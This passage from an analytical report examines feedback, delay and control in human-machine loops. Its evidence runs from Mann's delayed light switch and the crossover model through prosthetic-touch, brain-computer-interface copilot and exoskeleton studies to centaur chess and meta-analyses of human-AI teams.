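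Mann's argument is partly formal. Engineers with a good model of a machine can test whether its display reveals enough about it. No comparable model exists for the person, who isn't linear and keeps learning. The rank tests on the whole loop would need an equation for the wearer, but Mann's argument relies on a diagram of signal paths.

### The Digital Lightswitch

Kalman allows the observer any finite amount of time, but people using a machine may need feedback sooner. Mann's unpleasant light switch, which takes three to five seconds to respond and misses one press in ten, shows the problem. He made it in 2013 as an art installation called "Digital Lightswitch" and adjusted the delay and the failure rate to make it as frustrating as possible. He calls it a "Machine of Malice", meaning one that senses its user without giving prompt feedback.

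Suppose the light is off and somebody wants it on. The table shows how often they succeed if they press several times without waiting and the losses are independent.

| Quick presses | Chance that the light ends up on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 18% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 5 | 66% |

The light ends up on only if an odd number of presses get through. As the number of presses grows, the chance that it ends up on approaches 50%.

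A patient user who knows how the switch works does far better. They press once and wait five seconds. If the light is still off, they know the press was lost and can safely try again. Their chance of success is 90% after one press, 99% after two and 99.9% after three. If the delays are spread evenly between three and five seconds, the light takes an average of about 4.6 seconds to come on.

The rank tests don't apply to this switch, because it is random and jumps between separate states. It still meets Kalman's definition of observability in spirit, since five seconds of watching is enough to show what happened to a press, but it lacks immediate feedback. In *Immediate Observability of Discrete Event Systems with Application to User-Interface Design*, Oishi, Hwang and Tomlin study immediate observability, a stricter property, in systems that move from one distinct state to another, as the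 switch does. They point out that a display usually leaves out much of the true system, but people can still use the system safely if the display's designers choose well what to keep.

Mann and colleagues summarize their view as "feedback delayed is feedback denied". That is an exaggeration for a light bulb, because the feedback still arrives and a user who knows about the delay can make good use of it. But most users don't know about it, and a person steering something can't stop for five seconds after every movement.

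### How much delay can a person handle?

Delay can make a loop useless even when the display shows everything. In *Delay-incorporating observability and predictability analysis of safety-critical continuous-time systems*, Eskandari, Dumont and Wang (2015) therefore include the time a user needs to process information when they test whether a display is good enough for a task. A model of the person helps show how delay affects steering.

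Duane McRuer proposed the best-known one, the crossover model. It applies to tasks where a person sees an error and tries to cancel it, such as using a lever to keep a drifting dot on a target. Jackson explains in *Measuring Human Performance with a Parameter Tracking Version of the Crossover Model* that it represents the person and the machine together as a gain, an integration and a pure time delay. In other words, the dot moves back towards the target at a speed proportional to the error a moment earlier.

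The combined response is ωe^(−τs)/s. The crossover frequency ω, in radians per second, describes how strongly the person corrects. At 4 radians per second, a one-centimetre error produces a correction of four centimetres per second. The effective delay τ includes lags in nerves and muscles as well as transmission delays, according to *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020).

A late correction is a correction for where the dot used to be. If the dot is swinging from side to side and the correction arrives half a cycle late, it pushes the dot further away. Half a cycle is 180 degrees. The integration uses up 90 degrees of this and the delay uses up more. What remains is the phase margin:

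Phase margin = 90° − ω × τ × (180°/π)

Suppose a person corrects at 4 radians per second with a delay of 0.2 seconds. The delay adds a phase lag of 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 radians, or about 46 degrees. This leaves a phase margin of about 44 degrees, so the loop is stable. A video link that adds 0.25 seconds raises the total delay to 0.45 seconds and the lag to about 103 degrees. The margin falls to −13 degrees, and each swing of the dot is larger than the one before, although the person is correcting just as strongly and the picture is just as clear.

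According to *Adaptive Control* (2024), a loop becomes unstable when the extra delay exceeds the loop's phase margin, in radians, divided by its crossover frequency. Here that limit is 0.77 ÷ 4, or about 0.19 seconds.

The usual remedy is to correct more gently. The next table assumes that the person contributes 0.2 seconds of delay and shows how strongly they can correct when the machine adds more. The last column leaves a 45-degree margin, about the same as in the example without the video link.

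| Delay added by the machine | Total delay | Stable below | With a 45° margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 s | 7.9 rad/s | 3.9 rad/s |
| 0.25 s | 0.45 s | 3.5 rad/s | 1.7 rad/s |
| 2 s | 2.2 s | 0.71 rad/s | 0.36 rad/s |
| 4 s | 4.2 s | 0.37 rad/s | 0.19 rad/s |

When a shower's hot water takes a few seconds to arrive, people who turn the tap too eagerly make the water too hot, then too cold. They can avoid this by turning the tap a little and waiting to feel the change. A cyclist with delayed steering couldn't wait, because the bicycle would fall over in the meantime.

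Delay also limits how well Mann's electronic devices model loops that run through people. He writes that alignment errors in his apparatus for displaying radio waves approach zero as the gain increases without bound. A circuit with almost no delay can have a very high gain. In the crossover model, raising the gain also raises the crossover frequency, and if the person in the loop has a delay of 0.2 seconds, the phase margin falls to zero just below 8 radians per second.

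The crossover model has limits. *An Adaptive Pilot Model with Reaction Time-Delay* (2022) calls it a simple, fixed representation of pilots, for use with control systems that don't change over time. If the pilot and controller are both adapting, predicting their combined behavior is much harder. The model also suits unexpected errors, whereas a driver who can see a bend ahead starts turning early, which makes up for some of the delay.

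Practice helps with this kind of prediction. Kalman's fastest scheme for observing a plant contains an exact copy of the plant's dynamics, which predicts the next output and corrects itself when the prediction is wrong. An experienced rider presumably has something like this in their head, though much rougher. That would explain why Mann wants interfaces to stay the same for years, since a copy of a machine is only useful while the machine still behaves that way. It would also explain why the random delay in his light switch is so much worse than a constant four-second delay, which people could learn to expect.

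### When a machine stops feeling like part of the world

Much shorter delays can spoil an experience without making a loop unstable. At a US Air Force laboratory in the early 1990s, Louis Rosenberg developed an augmented reality system in which users handled virtual objects in a real setting. In *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, Rosenberg (2026) recalls that a mismatch of as little as 70 milliseconds between sight, sound and touch could stop people from accepting a virtual object as a real part of their surroundings.

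Rosenberg explains this with distal attribution, in which the brain assigns a sensation to something out in the world. A hiker who pushes a walking stick into mud feels the stick press differently against the hand, but perceives soft ground at the tip. This works with virtual objects only if the senses agree and what people perceive changes predictably with what they do. If someone puts a virtual book on a real desk and it sinks through, the illusion may fail even when the picture is sharp.

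The 70 milliseconds are a gap between two senses, while the delay in McRuer's model covers the whole loop, but their sizes can still be compared. Adding 70 milliseconds to the loop with a 44-degree margin would reduce the margin by another 16 degrees, to 28, so the person could still steer. A machine can therefore remain controllable after it stops feeling like an extension of the body. Mann wants both control and this feeling, and the feeling is probably harder to achieve. The comparison does not show whether the feeling also improves performance.

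### Tasks that are too fast for a person

With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the crossover model's limit of 7.9 radians per second is about 1.25 cycles per second. A 45-degree margin lowers it to about 0.6 cycles per second. A person therefore can't steady something that swings unpredictably several times a second, however good the display is. A machine has to make the moment-to-moment corrections in such tasks.

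This doesn't have to exclude the person altogether. In Vinod and colleagues' model, the human supplies the path for the system to follow and the automation works out the detailed commands. In a related arrangement, which engineers call supervisory control, the machine runs its own loop while a person monitors, instructs and reprograms it. Mann's camcorder, with its automatic exposure and manual override, is similar. The person is out of the fast loop but still part of a slower one, where reciprocal sensing then applies. The person needs to see where the machine is heading soon enough to change its course.

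An emergency stop can prevent harm only if there is enough time beforehand for the display to show the problem, the person to notice it and decide what to do, and the machine to stop. If the display takes one second, the person two and the machine one, the stop button can prevent only harms that are more than four seconds away. The same calculation matters for AI systems that act faster than their overseers can follow.

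Mann's light switch would fail this test badly if it controlled a circular saw, an example he doesn't use. Even when a press worked, the blade would keep turning for at least three seconds. One press in ten would do nothing, and the operator couldn't be sure of that until five seconds had passed.

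## Do people perform better with a machine they can feel?

Control theory can show that a person needs feedback from a machine, but not how much better they will perform with it. Researchers have measured the effect with prosthetic hands, brain-controlled robots and exoskeletons by adding or removing a signal between the person and the machine. Their studies were not designed to test Humanistic Intelligence, so any match between their results and Mann's six signal paths is an inference.

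### A robotic arm that returns touch

In 2021, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh described a robotic arm that its user could control with his brain and also feel. Their only participant was a man with tetraplegia (paralysis of all four limbs) from a spinal cord injury in the neck. He was 28 when surgeons implanted four small grids of electrodes in his brain.

Two of the grids recorded activity in the motor cortex, which controls movement, and a computer turned the recordings into commands. He could move the robotic hand in three dimensions, rotate its wrist and open or close its fingers at the same time. The other two grids stimulated the part of the brain that handles touch. When the robotic fingers met an object, sensors in the hand measured the force, and the computer sent small currents into the brain, with a stronger current for a firmer grip. He felt the contact in his own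 palm and fingers.

In Mann's terms, the stimulation added touch to the existing path from machine to person. The man could already see the robotic hand clearly in every trial, so the experiment tested whether touch adds anything to sight.

The main task was a modified clinical test of arm function with nine items. In eight of them, he had to pick up an object, different each time, and put it on a platform as fast as he could. In the ninth, he had to pour water from one cup into another. He tried each item three times per session, in four sessions with touch and then four without.

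| Measure | With touch | Without touch |
|---|---|---|
| Median score per session, out of 27 | 21 | 17 |
| Successful attempts, out of 108 | 81 | 78 |
| Median time for a successful attempt | 10.2 s | 20.9 s |
| Median time from touching an object to lifting it | 4.6 s | 13.3 s |
| Attempts that earned the top mark (under 5 s) | 15 | 1 |

Touch barely changed how often he succeeded, but it halved the time he took. Quicker grasping accounted for 88% of the improvement. A person can see where a robotic hand is but can't easily see whether its fingers have a firm hold. Without touch, he spent longer arranging the hand to make sure of his grip. With touch, he also reached for objects about 25% faster, even though he could feel nothing until the hand made contact. The researchers suggest that he moved more confidently because he knew he would feel the contact.

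The benefit was much smaller in a second task. He carried an object across a table as many times as he could in two minutes, and averaged 17.8 transfers with touch and 15.8 without. The difference, about 13%, was not statistically significant. Because the benefit of touch varied so much between tasks, even for the same man using the same arm, no single figure describes it.

The evidence that touch helped this participant is good, but one participant can only show that such a benefit is possible, not how common it is. The median time was 12.0 seconds in his slowest session with touch and 14.0 seconds in his fastest session without it. His scores with and without touch did not overlap either. If touch made no difference, two sets of four sessions would separate this completely only about 3% of the time.

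One weakness is that he did all the sessions with touch first, so something else could have made him slower later. However, his scores without touch matched those from 23 sessions over the previous two years, which suggests that he had returned to normal. The researchers also tested his control of the arm without stimulation each day. He steered slightly worse on the days with touch, so better decoding of his brain signals doesn't explain the result. But he almost certainly knew which condition he was in, and his expectations may have contributed to the result.

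The man improved immediately, which fits poorly with Mann's view that a device may need years of use. He had practised the tasks for about two years, but mostly without touch. The researchers think he could use the new signal straight away because he felt it in the hand, where touch belongs, whereas a person has to learn to interpret vibrations on some other patch of skin. Mann's radar clothing gives the second kind of signal. How long someone needs to practise may therefore depend largely on where and how the machine returns its signal.

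### Prosthetic hands that gained less

Many people with prosthetic hands use myoelectric ones, which respond to the electrical activity of muscles in the remaining part of the arm. *Upper limb prostheses*, a 2026 review, reports that most commercial models return no sensation, so users have to watch what the hand is doing.

Chappell, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the physical and psychological effects of combining multimodal feedback*, tested a cheaper kind of feedback that needs no surgery. Their armband has 15 small actuators that press on or vibrate against the upper arm to indicate the position and force of the hand's motors. They divided 28 people without limb differences into four groups. Two groups continuously controlled the hand's movements, and two could only trigger preset ones. Only one group in each pair received the armband's feedback.

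Feedback improved precision among people with continuous control. Without it, their median error was 54% larger when they had to match two positions at once, and their median error in grip force was 22% larger.

Chappell and colleagues did not find these gains in tasks closer to everyday life. Participants moved blocks between compartments, turned over cards in place of pages, and picked up small and heavy objects, and the four groups did not differ significantly. With only about seven people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest benefit, but they saw nothing like the halving of times in Pittsburgh.

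Their blindfold test suggests one reason. Participants tried to identify five objects, including a tuna can and a plastic strawberry, by grasping them. Guessing would give 20% accuracy. People with continuous control and the armband managed about 55%, but people with preset movements and no armband did almost as well. Chappell and colleagues suspect that the second group was listening to the motors. A preset grip closes at a constant speed, so the sound can help a listener work out what the fingers have touched. The hand already gave users feedback that nobody had designed, and a quieter motor might have made that feedback harder to use.

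Ten people with limb differences also took part, but all of them used continuous control with the armband, so their results can't show how much the armband helped. Two of them couldn't use it to identify objects at all, because a skin graft or nerve damage had reduced the sensation in their arms.

Implants can avoid damaged skin, but they have other problems. *First-in-human implementation of a bidirectional somatosensory neuroprosthetic system with wireless communication* (Cady, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2025) describes two men who had each lost a hand and were given an implant that records muscle activity and stimulates the nerves that once served the hand. Surgeons had to remove one man's implant after 15 weeks because of an infection. The other man lost contact with part of his system after 22 weeks, and a second operation only partly repaired it.

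He then tested a prosthetic hand with and without the restored touch. Touch did not significantly improve his performance in the initial trials, although he said it was helpful. He had used an earlier nerve implant for eight years, so unfamiliar sensations are unlikely to be the reason, but the muscle controls were new to him and could have held him back. Cady and colleagues had predicted "improved or equivalent" performance, which is also consistent with touch having no effect.

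More recent work is more favourable, at least for grasping. *Osseoperceptive EMG Feedback Improves Grasp Force Control in Myoelectric Prosthetic Hands* (2026) reports a benefit from letting users feel their own muscle signals through bone. *Mechanonociceptive tactile feedback enhances prosthetic grasp control during repeated human-in-the-loop interaction* (2026) reports better grasping with signals that imitate touch and pain. The man in Pittsburgh also gained most in grasping.

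Body-powered prostheses, a much older technology, may be the best everyday argument for feedback. The wearer typically operates one by pulling a cable with the shoulder, and feels the cable pull back when the hook closes on something. These prostheses outperform myoelectric ones in almost all tasks, according to Chappell and colleagues, who attribute this partly to continuous control, very little delay and the feedback that the wearer gets. But the two kinds of prosthesis differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback.

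Whether returned sensation improves life outside the laboratory is less certain. Cady and colleagues cite two short home trials in which users of touch-enabled hands reported better quality of life and more confidence in their abilities. *Optimizing electrotactile stimulation intensity for responses under cognitive load* (2026) is more cautious, stating that researchers have yet to establish such improvements and that results from homes vary a lot from person to person. It also gives rejection rates as high as 44% for upper-limb prostheses. *Neural Interfaces for Bidirectional Sensory Restoration in Limb Prostheses* (2026) shows that most of the evidence still comes from controlled tasks with objects.

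Returned sensation seems to help when a task depends on something the user can't easily see or hear, such as the moment of contact or the strength of a grip. It adds little when another sense already supplies the information, and it can't make up for a clumsy machine. The man in Pittsburgh improved most with the objects that suited his robotic hand, while some small objects stayed difficult because the fingertips met them at a bad angle. These results support a weaker requirement than Mann's, close to Vinod and colleagues' rule that a display should reveal whatever the task requires.

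### A copilot that guesses the goal

A machine can also help by interpreting its user's intent more accurately. In 2025 a team at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), led by Jonathan Kao, combined a brain-computer interface with what they call an AI copilot. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a wearable system that moves a cursor or a robotic arm and needs no surgery. The University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis* explains that the disadvantage of recording from outside the skull is a weak signal that is hard to separate from background noise.

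*Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, a 2026 review, outlines how the system works. A neural network extracts patterns from the brain signals, and a Kalman filter combines them with a prediction of how the user is trying to move. The decoder keeps adjusting to the user, while the copilot helps with the task. People usually want to reach something in particular, so once the copilot has identified which block the user wants, the remaining movements are fairly predictable.

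With the copilot, healthy participants hit targets with the cursor at 2.1 times their previous rate, and a paralysed participant at 3.9 times. The paralysed participant also used the robotic arm to pick up and move blocks, succeeding 93% of the time with the copilot but unable to complete the task without it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AI used to improve brain-computer interfaces for people with paralysis*, the bioengineer Eduardo Fernández, who was not part of the team, calls the study a preliminary proof of concept. It involved three healthy people and one patient, and its tasks did not imitate daily life.

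The gains are large, but they don't show how much the person contributed. A copilot that can see four blocks might move some of them correctly without any signal from the user's brain. One way to test this is to give it random signals in place of the user's and count how often it still succeeds. The person's contribution is the difference between that rate and 93%.

Fernández says that the AI assists "without taking control away from the user". That is true as long as the copilot guesses the user's goal correctly, because it then works toward the same goal. An overall success rate doesn't show what happens when the copilot guesses wrong, which is the more difficult case.

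As a simplified example, suppose a robot arm's speed is a weighted average of two commands. The user commands full speed to the left, while the copilot wrongly commands full speed to the right. If the copilot has 60% of the weight, the arm moves right at a fifth of full speed, and the user cannot stop it. If the copilot has 40%, the arm moves left as the user intended, but only at a fifth of full speed.

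A good copilot would detect the disagreement and reconsider, and how soon it does so depends on how reliable the user's signals are. For example, it might assign a 90% probability to the user wanting the red block when the user wants the blue one. It takes repeated brain readings, each of which points to the correct block with a known probability, and updates its estimate using the rules of probability. The table shows how long it takes on average to switch to the blue block, if the readings are independent.

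| How often one reading is correct | Lead that blue readings need over red ones | Average number of readings |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1 | 1.1 |
| 80% | 2 | 3.3 |
| 65% | 4 | 13.3 |

People with the noisiest signals would benefit most from a copilot, but they would also take longest to correct it. Treating the user's objections as noise is sensible when most of the signal is noise, so the copilot in this example isn't malfunctioning. Meanwhile, the arm keeps moving towards the red block, so the limits on delay and stopping time apply here too.

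Applying HI to this system goes beyond what its literature discusses, but Mann's Halt button suggests a remedy. The user needs a way to interrupt that doesn't use the same noisy channel. This could be a word or a glance for someone who can speak or move their eyes reliably. The arm should also show which block it has chosen before it moves, to give the user more time to object. If the noisy channel is the user's only one, the copilot would have to slow down at even weak signs of disagreement, which would lower its success rate.

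### Exoskeletons and the wearer's effort

An exoskeleton is a powered frame or suit that helps its wearer move. Engineers often tune exoskeletons by human-in-the-loop optimisation, in which a computer tries one pattern of assistance, estimates the wearer's energy use from their breathing, and uses that estimate to choose the next pattern.

*Optimizing exoskeleton assistance to improve walking speed and energy economy* (2024) describes how a computer tuned ankle exoskeletons for people aged 65 and over. They walked on a treadmill that matched their pace, while motors at the ankles pushed once per step. Four settings controlled how strong each push was, when it peaked, and how quickly it rose and fell. Every two minutes, the computer tried new settings, looking for ones that would let people choose a faster pace and use less energy. Training and optimisation took four hours, enough for at most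 120 patterns.

Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, wanted to avoid these long sessions. They built a virtual person with 208 muscles, wearing a virtual hip exoskeleton. Three neural networks learned together: one to imitate human movement, one to coordinate the muscles and one to control the exoskeleton. The training rewarded assistance that made the virtual muscles work less. It took eight hours on one graphics processor and covered walking, running and climbing stairs. The "experiment-free" method still used human data, since the virtual person learned to move from ten seconds of recorded motion per activity.

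They then transferred the controller to a real exoskeleton without further tuning and tested it on eight able-bodied people per activity. The next table compares their results with those of *A Single-Source Dual-Drive Flexible Knee Assistive Exoskeleton for Elderly Daily Locomotion* (2026), which reports on six people. The savings are relative to wearing no exoskeleton.

| Exoskeleton | Activity | Average energy saved |
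|---|---|---|
| Hip (Luo and colleagues) | Walking | 24.3% |
| Hip (Luo and colleagues) | Running | 13.1% |
| Hip (Luo and colleagues) | Climbing stairs | 15.4% |
| Knee (2026) | Level walking | 4.3% |
| Knee (2026) | Walking up a ramp | 12.0% |
| Knee (2026) | Climbing stairs | 5.4% |

Luo and colleagues say their savings are, to their knowledge, the largest for any portable hip exoskeleton. The results don't prove that simulation is better than tuning on people, because nobody tuned the same device both ways for the same wearers. The knee exoskeleton saved 10.0% on level ground compared with wearing it switched off, but that baseline includes the effort of carrying a device that isn't helping. The 4.3% figure is more relevant to someone deciding whether to wear it.

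Another hip exoskeleton adjusts its assistance to the wearer's heart rate. In *Adaptive hip exoskeleton control using heart rate feedback reduces oxygen cost* (2025), wearers used less oxygen with the device than without it on most parts of a varied route, even though it weighed 6 kilograms. The stairs took only about 15 seconds, which was too short for the assistance to adapt. On the flat indoor section at the start, oxygen use appeared to rise by 5.3%, probably because the wearers were still readjusting to the device.

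In both kinds of tuning from measured effort, the wearer's body is part of the feedback loop, but the wearer may not decide anything. A computer can measure a person's breathing and change an exoskeleton's push without the person knowing what the changes are for. The older walkers chose their own speed, and the computer took that into account, but it still selected the pushes.

This is a problem for the phrase "human in the loop". The optimiser needs measurements of the wearer's breath to choose its next pattern, so the wearer arguably meets Baum and Laux's definition of a human in the loop as a person whose contribution the process needs. The wearer also meets Mann's 2016 version of controllability, which requires only that the machine monitor them, but meets the 2001 version only if they can take over.

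Luo and colleagues tuned their controller without people, but its wearers have a more active part in the loop while moving. Sensors on the thighs measure the angle and speed of each leg, and the controller calculates a new push 100 times a second. If wearers change how they walk, the assistance changes too, and they presumably feel the difference at once. That is fairly close to Mann's cyclist. But the controller was trained to reduce effort, and the sensors don't measure what the wearer wants, which may be the opposite for someone walking for exercise.

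### Did users feel in control?

Sense of agency is the feeling that one is causing an action. It differs from embodiment, which is the feeling that a device is part of one's body, and from actual control. For example, a passenger with a toy steering wheel can feel that they are steering the car when they aren't.

The Pittsburgh researchers measured scores, times and movements. They inferred that the participant was more confident with touch from how fast and directly he moved. Luo and colleagues measured energy use, which doesn't show whether the person or the machine seemed to be doing the walking.

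Chappell and colleagues came closer by giving participants questionnaires about embodiment and workload at four points in the study. The groups with feedback scored significantly higher on questions about sensation, but not on the other embodiment questions. They felt more through the prosthesis, but didn't feel that it was more a part of them. The sessions were short, so this doesn't rule out Mann's claim that the feeling develops over years.

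For shared control, the thesis *Shared Autonomy for Neurally Controlled Systems* reports that participants felt more autonomous with an assistance method called IDA than with conventional methods, and preferred it. This encouraging result suggests that a machine can help a good deal without making its user feel like a passenger. However, the thesis compares one form of assistance with others, and how autonomous people say they feel is only indirect evidence of how much control they have.

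Natividad and Yeow (2026), in *Human Centric Embodied Intelligence for Soft Wearable Robotics*, argue that a good design must give wearers agency, meaning that they can understand, shape, consent to and override the assistance they get. This is very close to Mann's position. Natividad and Yeow also say that treating the wearer as an equal partner is a design stance, and that nobody has yet shown that current systems do it.

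A direct test would have to separate feeling in control from being in control. When the copilot guesses correctly, the arm does what the user wants whether the user or the copilot is steering, and the user will probably feel responsible for the movement. Researchers could ask participants to switch targets after the arm has started towards the red block, then measure how long the arm takes to turn towards the blue one and ask participants whether they felt that they had turned it.

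## Is a person joined to a machine more capable than the machine alone?

Minsky, Kurzweil and Mann predicted a superhuman "cyborg" in 2013. In the wording Mann repeated in 2016, "something much more powerful emerges from this synergy" once a wearable computer embodies HI and its intelligence matches the brain's. This is a bolder claim than saying that a person gains from a machine, because a person can gain a great deal without adding anything to the machine.

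The prediction is that a person joined to a machine will outperform both the person alone and the machine alone. The first part is often easy to satisfy. For example, people do long multiplication better with a pocket calculator than without one. The second part requires the person to contribute something the machine lacks, and someone who checks the calculator's answers by hand is unlikely to improve them. If the person wearing a computer adds nothing, the superhuman intelligence belongs to the computer rather than to the cyborg as a whole.

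### Chess teams

Chess provides useful evidence because a person, an engine (a chess-playing program) and a team of both can all play the same game. In early "Advanced Chess", people consulted engines while they played. According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), the hope was that the engine would calculate tactics while the person supplied judgement and long-term plans.

For a while, a person joined to a machine was more capable than the machine alone at chess. *Modeling the Centaur* (2024) recounts a series of "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008 in which human-machine teams called "centaurs" outperformed both the best humans and the best machines. The engines were already stronger than any person, whereas the 2013 prediction concerns a computer that only equals the brain, so the centaurs had achieved something more difficult, though only in chess.

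However, Marginal Revolution's *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (2024) explains that the person mostly decided which program to follow when several disagreed, so their contribution often wasn't chess judgement. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* gives time limits of 60 to 90 minutes, plus 15 to 30 seconds for each move, which left players time to do this. The former world champion Garry Kasparov thought handling several engines well could make up for being a weaker player. A centaur may therefore have beaten a single engine partly because it had more engines. A fairer opponent would have been a program that chose between the same engines, and by 2024 such programs had taken over that choice from people.

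No single tournament marks the end of the centaurs' advantage. Ozymandias (2019), a member of a centaur chess forum, lists later events in 2014 and 2017, each with a prize fund of $20,000, but says none recaptured the feel of the earlier ones. In February 2024, Marginal Revolution wrote that engines had for years been too strong for the old human role to make sense.

Correspondence chess, in which players can spend days on a move and consult engines, offers similar evidence. A post in *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, reports 126 draws and no decisive games in a world championship that began in 2022. The writer concludes that humans no longer matter at this level. The draws only show that one person with an engine can't beat another person with an engine. That would also happen if both teams played almost perfectly. Still, if engines already play that well, a person can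 improve on them very little.

*Modeling the Centaur* suggests that the difficulty is knowing when the weaker partner is right. The researchers simulated teams by pairing Maia, a chess program that imitates human players, with Leela, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing well between the two could in principle have produced large gains, but a chess expert could identify only a small part of their relative advantages, and the expert's contribution soon levelled off.

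People disagree about how far to generalise from this. In *Gwern about centaurs*, Gwern claims that in any useful combination of human and machine, the human will become a liability within ten years. A reader called norswap objects that chess has limited options and no hidden information, unlike most human activities. Gwern answers that centaur enthusiasts happily generalised from chess when the centaurs were winning. That is fair criticism of the enthusiasts, but it doesn't answer norswap. Chess also has a fixed goal, so a person can contribute only better moves, whereas in most other work somebody has to decide what the goal is.

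### What happens on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) looked for the same pattern across many tasks. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper calls it "human augmentation" when the pair does better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" when the pair does better than either alone.

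They report each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, corrected for small samples. A positive figure means the pair did better.

| Comparison | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better partner alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
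| The same, in creation tasks | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, when the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

People paired with a machine usually did better than people working alone. The effect size (g) was 0.64, so if scores follow a bell curve, the average pair did better than about 74% of people working alone. But on average, pairs did worse than whichever partner was better alone.

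About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, the average effect was a gain, but this average came from only 34 results, and the true effect could easily be zero. The difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creative work divides more naturally, with the person supplying an idea and the AI filling in the routine parts.

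The last two rows matter most for the cyborg prediction. People who were better than the AI did better still with its help, while people who were worse than the AI lowered its performance. A computer exactly as capable as its wearer would fall between these cases, and the averages give no sign of a jump to superhuman performance there.

### When should a person overrule the machine?

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right. A person who would get 70 right on their own sees each of the AI's answers and can override it. They correct 5 of the AI's 10 mistakes but also override 10 of its 90 right answers. The pair ends up with 90 + 5 − 10 = 85 right answers, which is more than the person would get alone but fewer than the AI would.

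This person did fairly well, catching half of the AI's mistakes and leaving eight out of nine of its right answers alone. But the AI gave nine times as many right answers as wrong ones, so the person had far more chances to spoil a right answer than to fix a wrong one. For yes-or-no questions, the pair beats the AI alone only if more than half of the person's overrides are correct. If a is the AI's accuracy, the share of wrong answers the person overrides must be more than a ÷ (1 − a) times the share of right answers they override.

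The table assumes that the person always catches half of the AI's mistakes. The right-hand column gives the share of the AI's correct answers that the person can override before the pair does worse than the AI alone.

| AI's accuracy | Right answers the person can afford to override |
|---|---|
| 60% | 33% |
| 73% | 18% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.51% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |

A person whose skill stays the same can therefore go from improving a machine's results to making them worse, simply because the machine gets better. Assuming constant skill is probably generous, since the mistakes left in a very accurate system may be harder to spot.

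In one experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues describe, adding a person to an AI lowered accuracy on one task and raised it on another. The AI alone was 73% accurate at both detecting fake hotel reviews and classifying pictures of birds, and the participants for both tasks came from the same pool. With hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate and the pair 69%, so for every 100 reviews people spoiled four more of the AI's answers than they fixed. With birds, people alone were 81% accurate and the pair 90%, so for every 100 pictures people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 mistakes.

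The people judging hotel reviews could still have helped the AI. If their mistakes were independent of the AI's, they would disagree with it on about 48 reviews in 100. The AI would be right in about 33 of those cases and the person in about 15. Somebody who always knew which of the two to trust would reach 88% accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than an AI at a task are also worse at knowing when to trust it, which would explain why the people didn't help in practice.

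Dividing the work beforehand avoids some of these decisions. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI. In those three, the pair outperformed the better of the two working alone by an average of 0.22, but with so few experiments the true effect could be a loss.

### Newer AI systems

Most of the AI in those experiments classified or predicted things instead of generating text or images. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis with generative AI and an almost entirely new set of studies. They collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, starting partly from earlier reviews in fields such as clinical medicine, software engineering, education and creative work.

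The pattern hardly changed. Pairs beat people working alone by 0.53 and lost to the better partner working alone by 0.35. The measured loss is larger than in 2024, but the confidence intervals overlap, so the true loss may not have grown. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out the most unusual experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant.

Only 171 of the 1,955 results came from experiments that also measured the AI alone. Most research on working with AI therefore can't show whether a person improves the AI's performance, even when it shows convincingly that the AI improves the person's. The results also vary so much that the averages are a poor guide to any particular use, such as in one hospital or software company.

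Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, whether compared with the person alone or with the better of the two working alone. This fits the 2024 suggestion about dividing tasks, but the comparison is exploratory. Experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues made many comparisons without correcting for the number. They also included only peer-reviewed experiments, and because review takes time, their figures probably don't reflect the newest AI systems.

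### Work that AI does without people

AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks, did most of the work in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2026 analysis. They screened 15,495 records, reviewed the 2,403 that looked relevant and extracted numbers from the 420 papers they kept. The researchers designed the study and checked 30 papers at each stage. An agent built on a different family of models checked the numbers from another 30 papers and found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size.

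In mathematics, people can have even less to do. *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that solving 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic, must take exponential time. According to the paper's record, an internal version of Anthropic's model Claude found the core algorithm on October 16 with "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The result also exists in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs.

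People had built the model and presumably chosen the problem, but no one helped it search for the algorithm. The machine alone was enough for this problem. Human understanding of the paper is rated "some parts" in the record, and anyone trying to improve on the machine's work would first have had to understand it.

Anthropic describes another result, which began when Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about the zeros of a function used to study prime numbers. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, which found a new lower bound related to the problem. Sumner's messages were mostly variations on "keep going", and Anthropic thinks they helped Claude get over its initial doubts.

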